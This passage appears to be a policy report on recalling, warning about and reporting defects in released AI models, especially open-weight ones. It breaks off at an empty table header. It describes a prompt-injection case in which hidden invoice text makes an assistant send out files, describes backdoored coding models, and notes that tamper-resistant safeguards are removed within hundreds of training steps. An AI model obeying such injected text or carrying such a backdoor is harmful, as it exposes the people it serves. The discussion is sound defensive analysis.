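A company that publishes weights can't replace other people's copies the way Google can with Gemini Nano. The publisher can stop offering the file, ask other sites to stop, or publish a better version. How much these steps achieve depends on where the copies have gone and whether the people who hold them want the defect fixed.

### Where the copies go

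Suppose a developer publishes a model on Hugging Face on a Monday. By Friday, other people have uploaded identical copies, called mirrors, to other sites. Someone has compressed the model to fit on a laptop, a company has fine-tuned it to summarise medical notes, and a cloud company is serving the original to paying customers. Thousands of people have saved the file on their own machines, where nobody else can see it. If the developer finds a defect on Saturday, most of these copies probably have it too, though compression or fine-tuning may have hidden it or made it worse.

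Users may also not know which released model a product is built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. If Moonshot had announced a defect in it before then, Cursor's customers would not have known that the defect concerned them, and would have depended on Anysphere to notice the announcement and act on it.

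### What each remedy reaches

| Remedy | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the model's page | Future downloads from that page | Existing downloads, and copies on other sites |
| Asking hosts to remove copies | Public copies that the hosts can recognise | Private copies, many altered ones, and sites that refuse |
| Ending the licence | Companies that respect licences and know which model they use | People who ignore the licence, and people whose licence the developer can't revoke |
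| Publishing a corrected version | New users, and holders who choose to switch | Holders who don't hear of it or prefer the old version, and derivatives that nobody rebuilds |
| Offering an add-on filter | Deployers who install it | Anyone who leaves it out or turns it off |

Deleting the model's download page, which is a withdrawal in the legal sense, can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread. Someone who would have found the model on that page a month later may not bother to look for a copy elsewhere.

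A host can easily find exact copies of a withdrawn model. Identical files have the same checksum, whatever their names, so the host could compare each upload's checksum with those of withdrawn models. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its checksum, so finding modified copies would require less reliable tracing methods that researchers are still developing. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their content rules.

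Licences are a weak way to withdraw a released model. Some, such as the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, grant an irrevocable right to use the work, so the developer can't end them for someone who has kept to the terms. Other licences ban particular uses, but the developer has to discover violations and enforce the ban, perhaps in another country. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used despite an explicit prohibition. A large company that lost its licence would probably stop using the model, but a criminal would not.

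A corrected version reaches more people, but several parties may have to rework it first. For example, a clinic might run a compressed copy of the medical model described above. After the developer corrects the original, the company that made the medical version has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected weights and test the result, and then someone has to compress it again. If any of them has lost interest in the project, the clinic's copy stays uncorrected unless the clinic does the work itself.

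An add-on filter avoids this chain because a deployer can often use the same filter with many versions of a model. Such filters do little against deliberate misuse, but the UK AI Security Institute considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies to build into their products.

The filter also has to accompany the weights. In August 2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two services running the same Moonshot model. Moonshot's own service had a filter in front of the model, but another company's service, which ran the published weights, did not. A customer who switched from Moonshot to the other company for a lower price could lose a safeguard without realising it.

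### Withdrawals by Microsoft, Google and LAION

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

At least one commercial host also had a copy. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that Microsoft withdrew the model almost as soon as OctoAI had made it available to customers. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral AI model Microsoft had built it from, so someone searching OctoAI's service for the name WizardLM might have missed it.

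Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because a test had been missed, so the surviving copies may have been harmless. The case is better evidence of how fast copies spread than of whether they cause harm. The model came from a well-known company, and people copied it within a few hours and uploaded it again to keep it available.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, was narrower. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. On 31 October, Google said it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try models, "to prevent confusion". VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reports that Gemma remained available through Google's API. People could still download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*.

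Google therefore left in place the copies it could not change, as well as a hosted copy that it could have changed. It wanted to keep people who weren't developers from treating Gemma as a source of facts. Its response may have reduced the number of people who read false claims, but the model was just as likely to generate them.

In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) objected that the company had not contained Gemma. She wrote that developers had already put its weights into hundreds of applications and that more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could shut them down only on its own servers.

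Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's flagship hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. This suggests that Google could have made Gemma more accurate, although Gemini may have advantages that a small downloadable model lacks. Developers would probably have been willing to use a more accurate version of Gemma, because few want a product that falsely accuses people of crimes.

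LAION, a German non-profit organisation, went further than Microsoft or Google by repairing what it had withdrawn. Its dataset, LAION-5B, consisted of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel had compared images in the dataset with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, and used classifiers to find more. The study identified 1,008 links to images that were, or were likely to be, such material.

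LAION (2024) describes the correction step by step:

1. On 19 December 2023, it took down the dataset and every derivative of it that it knew of and could reach. It urged everyone who held a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.
2. From February to April 2024, it collected fingerprints of known material from Thiel and from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It compared them with fingerprints of LAION-5B's images that it had computed a year earlier, so its staff never had to open a suspect link.
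3. It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead.
4. On 30 August 2024, it published a corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links.

LAION also gave people a way to repair an old copy without downloading everything again. They could compare their list with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new one. Because LAION had removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, the comparison would not reveal which few had linked to illegal images.

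A developer can't repair a model's weights as neatly as a dataset. Each link in a dataset is a separate entry, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. Training a model on a set of images affects many weights at once, and the model also uses those weights for other tasks. Cleaning LAION-5B did not fix the models already trained on it, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* shows. The company Runway took down one old version of Stable Diffusion around the time of LAION's reissue, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

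### Fixes that users want and capabilities they want to keep

LAION issued the same notice and corrected version of LAION-5B for everyone who held the dataset. A research laboratory had strong reason to clean its copy, since the links to illegal images exposed it to legal trouble and were of no use to its work, but someone looking for such images had reason to keep the original list.

Whether holders want the corrected version matters more than how serious the defect is. A hospital that learns its model recommends dangerous doses will want it, and so will a company whose model crashes on long documents. The same goes for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or situation sets off. For instance, a coding model might insert a security flaw whenever it works on a certain company's software. That company would replace the model once it knew, but it might have to learn of the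 flaw from someone else, because a developer that planted a backdoor deliberately would not announce it.

Notice and a new version can do a lot about defects like these, even if they never reach every copy. They can do very little about a dangerous capability that some people downloaded the model to use. The effect of a correction is roughly:

share of harm removed = harmful uses by holders who switch ÷ all harmful uses

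The completion rate, meaning the share of users who install a corrected model, is not always a good measure of how much harm the correction prevents. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a medical model equally often, and it gives all of them the same bad advice. If 700 install the corrected version, the correction removes 70 percent of the harm. But if 1,000 people hold a model that can write malware and ten of them use it for that, the other 990 could all switch to a safer version, for a completion rate of 99 percent, without preventing any attacks.

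Users who want to keep a capability can copy models before a website removes them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing website Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Many users had been making sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how hundreds of users organised to save the models before Civitai removed them. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names like "Test model" and kept a separate index of what each one did.

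Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing their models. Advance notice is usually a courtesy to users, and businesses that have to replace a model need it, but here it also gave archivists time to save copies. A host should probably remove a dangerous model first and explain afterwards.

The ban still had some effect. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were at most a tenth of the total. Users may have kept others privately or put them elsewhere, and they probably saved the most popular ones first. But casual visitors could no longer find these models by searching for a celebrity's name, so delisting does more to stop them than to stop determined users.

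A few determined people can do most of the damage from hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September 2026 finding that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The model's ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites public reports that the attacker behind a series of breaches at South Korean banks that autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such an attacker has no reason to install a version that is worse at hacking.

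Many people have good reasons to keep a capability that others could misuse. A security engineer who tests a bank's defences wants a model that can find and exploit weaknesses, and would be reluctant to replace it with one that can't. Once the weights are public, the bank's best protection is to repair its own software before someone uses the model to attack it.

Some defects lie between these two kinds. A corrected model may be safer but slower, or it may refuse more harmless requests, so only some users will accept it. Sometimes the defect hurts an outsider and hardly affects the user. The senator whom Gemma defamed, for example, cared about the fault much more than most people who ran the model. Developers can make such fixes more attractive by bundling them with improvements. The UK AI Security Institute suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one to make the old version obsolete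 sooner. This works on users who want the best model available, but those who want the old model for its defect can keep using it.

### How long replacement takes

Even a company willing to replace a model may need time. In November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China warned that American companies risked becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley's summary, they predicted that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

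The chairs' foreword says that replacing an individual product derived from an AI model "can take months of work", and that tracing such products is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. It mentions years and billions of dollars only in connection with earlier Chinese technology, especially the Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

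DoorDash's experience fits the lower figure. The company told investigators that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could end most of its other uses almost immediately. IANS reports that each of the company's 25 approved Chinese model families had cost at least $5,000 to run, so most were serious uses that DoorDash could still end quickly.

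Both estimates could be right. A company that knows which models it uses can replace them in days or months. Clearing them from a whole economy could take years, since many companies don't know which models are in the products they buy. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. Their main worry is Chinese influence, but the list would be just as useful for an ordinary defect. A hospital could use it to check whether a warning about a model applied to any of its software.

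A corrected version of the same model should also be easier to adopt than a rival's model, because the company can keep its hardware, its prompts and most of the surrounding code. It still has to test that the new weights do the job as well as the old ones, and judging by DoorDash's embedded model, this can be the slow part.

### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can't take back a dangerous capability once the weights are published, so it has a strong reason to leave that capability out of the model before release. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated the available methods using their best judgement and considered two especially important. The first is curating the training data, which makes the model less risky to release. The second is an audit by people with full access to the weights, who can measure how dangerous the model might become if someone alters it.

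Curating the data means removing documents about a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns it. Ordinary safety training leaves the knowledge in place, and people who download the model can often undo that training quickly and cheaply.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between the Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested how well the effects of filtering training data last. The researchers removed text related to biological threats, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The paper reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They were more resistant than the alternatives to every attack but one. According to the Institute, filtering was more than ten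 times as effective as defences that developers add after training, and the models lost little of their general ability.

The researchers also trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. This harmless training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it weakened some of the defences that the researchers had added later. This finding is useful because many people who fine-tune a model do not intend to make it less safe.

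Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. A larger gap in the protection is that a filtered model could still answer questions about the missing subject when the researchers gave it a relevant text. People increasingly connect models to web search, so a model may be able to look up what its developer filtered out. A filtered model may be worse at finding this material, as novices usually search less well than experts, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

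Results also vary with the subject and the method. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on narrower topics or on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. One team found that the filtering it tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

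### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

Hacking is a difficult subject to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot tried it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. Moonshot then tested both on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

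| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

This is unusually good evidence because the comparison version shows what the same model could do with the material left in. The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Yet the released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor, because Moonshot's other improvements added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

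The timing of the filtering may be part of the explanation. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later stage, the model would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about software flaws. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance* filtered out its target material from the start of training. General coding skill probably matters too, because a model that can repair a program has much of the skill needed to attack it.

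DeepSeek's score suggests another limit on what one developer can do, since someone who wanted a more capable hacking model than K3.1 Pro could already download one. Moonshot's restraint would be more effective if other developers matched it. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, describes the growing cyber capabilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

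Moonshot's cuts nevertheless took little useful capability away from its users. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can therefore remove some dangerous material and remain competitive, which weakens the commercial argument against trying.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also train a finished model to resist changes. They may try to make it forget a subject, which is called unlearning, or simulate attacks during training so that later attacks have less effect. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's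 general knowledge and fluency.

Inventors of a defence test it against the attacks they had in mind, but an attacker can choose others. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this problem with a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The paper describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, where each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. A developer that relied on one team's favourable result could badly overestimate how long its safeguards would last.

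Making an attacker run more training steps doesn't necessarily add much protection either. Computers carry out training steps quickly, and Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands would discourage a determined attacker. Obtaining suitable training data might be a greater obstacle, but nobody knows how great.

Most developers don't publish tests before release in which they deliberately try to make their model more dangerous. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had done so. For published weights, such a test is more informative than one on the unaltered model.

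Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, in five areas:

| Area | Problems | An example of what researchers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent |
| Training that resists tampering | 3 | How to make a model forget a subject for good |
| Tests under tampering | 4 | How to test thousands of models at a reasonable cost |
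| Staged deployment | 3 | Whether part of a model can stay secret on the developer's server |
| Tracing models | 3 | How to identify a model after someone has changed it |

Only the work on tracing would directly help a developer find copies already in circulation. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. The Institute expects the main obstacle to be persuading platforms that distribute models to adopt the methods.

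Staged deployment gives the developer more time to correct the model. In a split deployment, users run most of the model on their own machines, but part of it stays on the developer's server, where the developer can change it or switch it off. This is slow because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and researchers don't yet know how easily a user could reconstruct the withheld part. It also takes away much of what people want from open weights, since nobody can run the model without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues see it as a step toward full release.

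A simpler method is to host the model for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For up to 12 days, it could have corrected the model for every user. A delay that long could reveal an obvious fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but it would have been too short to reveal Waymo's school bus defect, whose first known case came a month after the faulty software was released.

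## Warning users and others about a defect

A developer that can't correct or take back copies of its model can still warn people about a defect. The warning works as long as someone hears it and can respond by adding a filter, switching models or checking old results. American courts and EU law impose duties to warn, though judges and lawmakers had products like snow blowers and routers in mind.

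### The American duty to warn after a sale

In the United States, judges in each state have made much of the law on defective products. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, summarises such law in books called Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 10 of its 1998 Restatement on products liability makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned. A reasonable seller would do so if:

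- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property;
- it can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk;
- it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it; and
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

All four conditions must hold. The duty can arise even if the product had no legal defect when it was sold, for example because nobody could have known of the danger then.

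In *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 but held that Ariens owed no warning to John Lewis, a second-hand buyer of its snow blower, because he belonged to a group "too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify. Ariens made and sold the machine in 1966. Studies in 1971 and 1975 described accidents with snow blowers and recommended warnings. Lewis bought the machine in 1982 and lost four fingers to it in 1988. A lower court in the same case had suggested an exception for dangers so urgent and widespread that a manufacturer would have to warn later owners through the internet and the press.

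The Restatement's commentary urges courts to be careful about imposing a post-sale duty to warn, since finding and contacting users years after a sale can be very expensive. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes a description of post-sale warnings as "timeless" and a "monster duty". States differ in their approach. Iowa has adopted section 10, New York weighs similar factors, and a federal court concluded that Nebraska would impose no such duty.

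The duty to recall, in section 11, is much narrower. A seller is liable only if it fails to act reasonably in recalling a product after a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller chose to start one. A jury therefore cannot decide for itself that a company should have recalled a product, as it can with a warning. NHTSA can order the recall of a car, but no American regulator has a clear power to order the recall of a chatbot or a file of weights, so a duty to warn may be the only one that a court would enforce. A developer that announces a voluntary recall and then only deletes the download page could still face a claim that it carried out the recall carelessly.

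Both sections apply to products that a company distributes commercially, and the Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. Courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product. Free model weights might count as commercially distributed if the company released them to promote a paid service.

### Applying section 10 to AI models

| Condition | Hosted | Fleet-owned | Open-weight |
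|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows of the risk, or should | Usually, from logs and complaints | Usually, from the vehicles' logs | Often only if an outsider reports it |
| It can identify people to warn | Its direct customers, but seldom a deployer's users | Passengers, but not other road users | Some cloud companies and public projects, but few private holders |
| A warning can reach them, and they can act | Yes, by email or in the app | Passengers can decline a ride; schools and road crews can take precautions | Through public notices; holders can add protection or stop using the model |
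| The risk justifies the burden | Often, because a notice is cheap | Often, for the same reason | Often for a public notice, seldom for tracing every holder |

A hosted provider whose logs record its model giving dangerous advice would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known. A publisher of weights sees much less and might be tempted to avoid finding out. But section 10 also covers what a seller reasonably should know, so ignoring many complaints would be a poor defence. A publisher that also serves the model through its own API can discover a defect there and infer that the downloaded copies have it too.

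Most people who run downloaded weights are as hard to identify as Lewis was, but their case for a warning is stronger in one respect. Lewis bought his machine years after the studies came out, so a warning sent when they came out would not have helped him, and the lower court asked how often Ariens should have repeated it and "through what medium". A notice can stay on a model's download page for years, so later visitors will see it.

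A publisher can also find some of the people who already use its model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged. They found references to them in 5,040 projects. A publisher could search for its own model the same way and write to the projects' owners.

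According to the Restatement's commentary, the duty to warn under Section 10 can extend beyond buyers to anyone who can reduce the risk. Waymo sends no recall letters because it owns its cars, but a court could still find that it should have warned its passengers. Once the provider of a hosted model has fixed a defect, warning users is useful only if they still have something to do, such as checking medical summaries that the faulty version wrote.

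### Notices that EU law requires

The AI Act will require a provider to notify others when it has reason to think its high-risk AI system does not comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, the provider must inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, importers and authorised representative. It must also immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product laws, such as AI in medical devices.

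If a company discovers that its hiring software marks down older applicants in a way that breaches the Act, it must tell the employers that use the software, but Article 20 doesn't require it to tell the applicants. The software company must give this notice even if its software runs on someone else's open-weight model. The model's developer does not become the provider of a high-risk system merely because someone built one with its weights.

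Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to notify users of certain security problems. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must tell the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. It must also tell them about any steps they can take to protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the national cybersecurity team that received its report can inform users instead.

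The CRA sets no fixed deadline for telling users. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, adds that it prescribes no format either. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidance advised companies to decide how much to tell users based on the risk, because technical details could help attackers. This is sensible as long as companies still warn users, who can disconnect a vulnerable program without knowing exactly how the attack works.

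The duty to notify users covers products that were already on the market, unlike the duty to supply security updates. Users of a chatbot program that went on sale in 2025 may never have a legal right to updates, but they should still hear about an exploited vulnerability.

The CRA gives open-source software stewards a narrower duty, which is to notify users when a severe incident affects the systems they provide for developing the software. For example, a foundation would have to tell a program's users if attackers broke into its servers and inserted malicious code into the program. If attackers exploited an ordinary flaw in the finished program, a steward involved in its development would have to tell the authorities, but apparently not the users. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3*, a guide for open-source projects, recommends notifying affected users in both cases, which for most projects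 means a public notice.

A developer that publishes only a file of weights probably has no duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to warn users or others about a defect, because the Act probably doesn't count the file as software. A company that sells a program containing those weights must notify its users.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers and software companies usually handle a newly discovered flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

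1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software.
2. The company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix while both sides keep the details secret.
3. They agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report.
4. The company releases the fix, and one or both of them publish an advisory that describes the flaw and the affected versions.

*P2Patch* (2026), a study of automated software repair, found that some official fixes had left part of the original flaw open. The researchers reported nine such gaps privately to eight software projects. Until each project released a fix, they withheld the working attacks and published only the general kind of weakness.

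Hosted AI services can use the same procedure. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack in which someone who can observe a chatbot's encrypted traffic infers the topic of a conversation. The researchers notified 28 providers from June 2025 and published in November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft had introduced defences, and their customers did not have to install anything. Other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never answered repeated messages. Once the flaw was public, those providers' customers could still respond to it by avoiding sensitive topics on a shared network or changing provider.

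Secrecy is easier to justify when it will end with a fix. From December 2027, the CRA will require a manufacturer to publish information about a vulnerability once a security update is available, though the manufacturer may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing earlier would be too risky. The EU's public vulnerability database will list a flaw reported under the CRA only after a fix or other protective measure exists.

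When a language model has a defect, there may be no fix to wait for before warning users. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and conclude that there is no simple and robust way to patch a language model. A lasting repair would probably require retraining the model, and even then attackers could keep using the old version.

### Publishing a flaw that will stay open

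Suppose hidden text in an invoice can make an open-weight office assistant send a company's files to a stranger. A warning would let careful companies stop the assistant from sending files without approval. But attackers would also learn which assistant to target, and companies that missed the warning could remain exposed as long as they kept the old model.

Whether the warning reduces the number of attacks depends on how many companies protect themselves and how much it encourages attackers. Let *s* be the share of companies that respond with effective protection, and let *k* be the number of times more likely an attack on each of the others becomes. The warning reduces the total number of successful attacks if:

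*s* > 1 − 1/*k*

For example, suppose 1,000 companies use the assistant and, without a warning, attackers would succeed against 5 percent of them, or 50 companies. Suppose also that a warning doubles the risk to unprotected companies to 10 percent. If 600 companies protect themselves, 40 of the remaining 400 become victims. If only 300 do, 70 of the remaining 700 become victims. The warning reduces the number of victims only if more than half the companies protect themselves. If 60 percent did, roughly the share of recalled cars that get repaired, the warning would help as long as the risk to the others stayed below two and a half times its original level.

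There is little evidence on the size of *k* for AI models, but it should be close to 1 when attackers already know about the flaw. In that case a warning is worthwhile at almost any level of response. This is a good reason for the CRA to require user notices about exploited vulnerabilities without waiting for a patch.

Attackers may also find a flaw without help. Zingg and colleagues write that finding vulnerabilities in language models currently depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that attackers may have more incentive than defenders to use it. With downloaded weights, attackers can search in private for as long as they like. If they would soon have found the flaw anyway, keeping it secret only leaves deployers unprepared.

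While they wait for the developer's fix, deployers can filter the model's inputs, require a person to approve risky actions, or stop using the model for a particular task. The developer of the office assistant could tell companies not to let it send files after reading outside documents, without publishing the text that triggers the flaw. Attackers would still learn roughly where to look, but they would have to find the triggering text themselves.

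Keeping a jailbreak secret prevents less misuse when the model can be downloaded, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the safety training. But the same jailbreak may also work on hosted models, since researchers have often developed attacks on open-weight models and then applied them to closed ones. Hosted providers should therefore hear about the jailbreak first, so they have time to respond.

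When the defect is a dangerous capability, a warning is most useful to the people attackers might target. If a published model turns out to be unusually good at breaking into a certain brand of router, the manufacturer needs the details privately so that it can fix the router before more attackers find out.

### Flaws that pass from one model to another

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model inherits the model's flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Models from different companies can also share a weakness, even if neither was built from the other. A researcher who finds such a flaw may have to warn a dozen companies, and there is no standard way to do it.

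*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Most collected little beyond the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

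FLARE-AI proposes a single open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, for reporting flaws. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows the others only where they are relevant. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The person who found the flaw can send the report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, or download it without sending it to anyone. By default the system keeps no central copy, which avoids creating a store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

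*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would tag each report and send it to organisations subscribed to matching tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. The proposal also includes legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

Tags would suit open-weight models particularly well, because a deployer could subscribe to one without the developer knowing who the deployer was. But the deployer would have to know which model its product was built on. Before an outsider identified the Moonshot model behind Cursor's Composer 2, Cursor's customers would not have known which tag to follow. FLARE-AI doesn't yet handle flaws that pass down through fine-tuning, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. They also haven't measured whether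 their form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### How to reach people who run open models

The obvious place for a warning is the model card, the page that describes a model and its limits on a site like Hugging Face. A notice at the top takes almost no effort to add and reaches people who are deciding whether to download the model. It is less likely to reach those who already have it, since they have little reason to return to the page.

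The study by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that warnings on the platform often don't reach users. Public code on GitHub still referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22 percent. One of them, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Other people had made 24 derivatives of it, and only four had switched to a safer file format. The security scanner had not checked most of the derivatives, so their pages might show no warning.

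These figures don't show how many developers saw a warning and ignored it. Some may have chosen the model before the scanner flagged it, and programmers use the model that appeared most often in the code only for testing. The study also covered files that can run malicious code and models with hidden backdoors, rather than models that give bad answers. Still, developers may never see a warning, because programs commonly download a model by name and nobody has to open the page where the warning appears.

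When a program requests a model with a known defect, the hosting platform could have the download software display a warning or ask for confirmation. This wouldn't help people who saved the file earlier and run it offline, but it would reach many developers the next time they download the model to a new machine.

Developers can also publish a security advisory, a short notice that gives the affected versions, the danger and the recommended action. It should include the checksums of the affected files, so that someone with a renamed copy can recognise it. GitHub already alerts many project owners when their projects use a software package with a known vulnerability. A similar service for models would need a standard way for projects to list the models they use.

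Mailing lists can reach people who never visit the model's page. Open-source developers use public lists to announce security flaws and private ones to give a few trusted organisations time to prepare. A developer of open weights could use a private list to warn the cloud companies that serve its model about a defect a few days before everyone else. Those companies could then add a filter for many customers at once. Each extra member of the list makes a leak more likely, however.

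A publisher can also ask people to register before they download a model, which Hugging Face supports. Compulsory registration would give the publisher a contact list, but it would deter some legitimate users and send others to copies on sites that don't require it. Registration could instead be optional, for people who want emails about serious defects. Criminals wouldn't sign up, but hospitals and companies like Airbnb would have good reason to, and they are the holders most likely to act on a warning.

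## Reporting incidents to authorities

A company can report an incident to the authorities or warn users without any control over the model involved. But to report it, the company has to know about the incident, and most legal deadlines start only when it finds out.

### The main rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the last amendments aligned the act with California's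 law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, refused.

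The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. In practice, it will not take effect until the Act's rules on those systems begin to apply, the first of them in December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied to downloadable products within its scope since September 2026. For cars, NHTSA has required crash reports since June 2021 under a standing general order, which it last relaxed in June 2025.

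| Rule | Event | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
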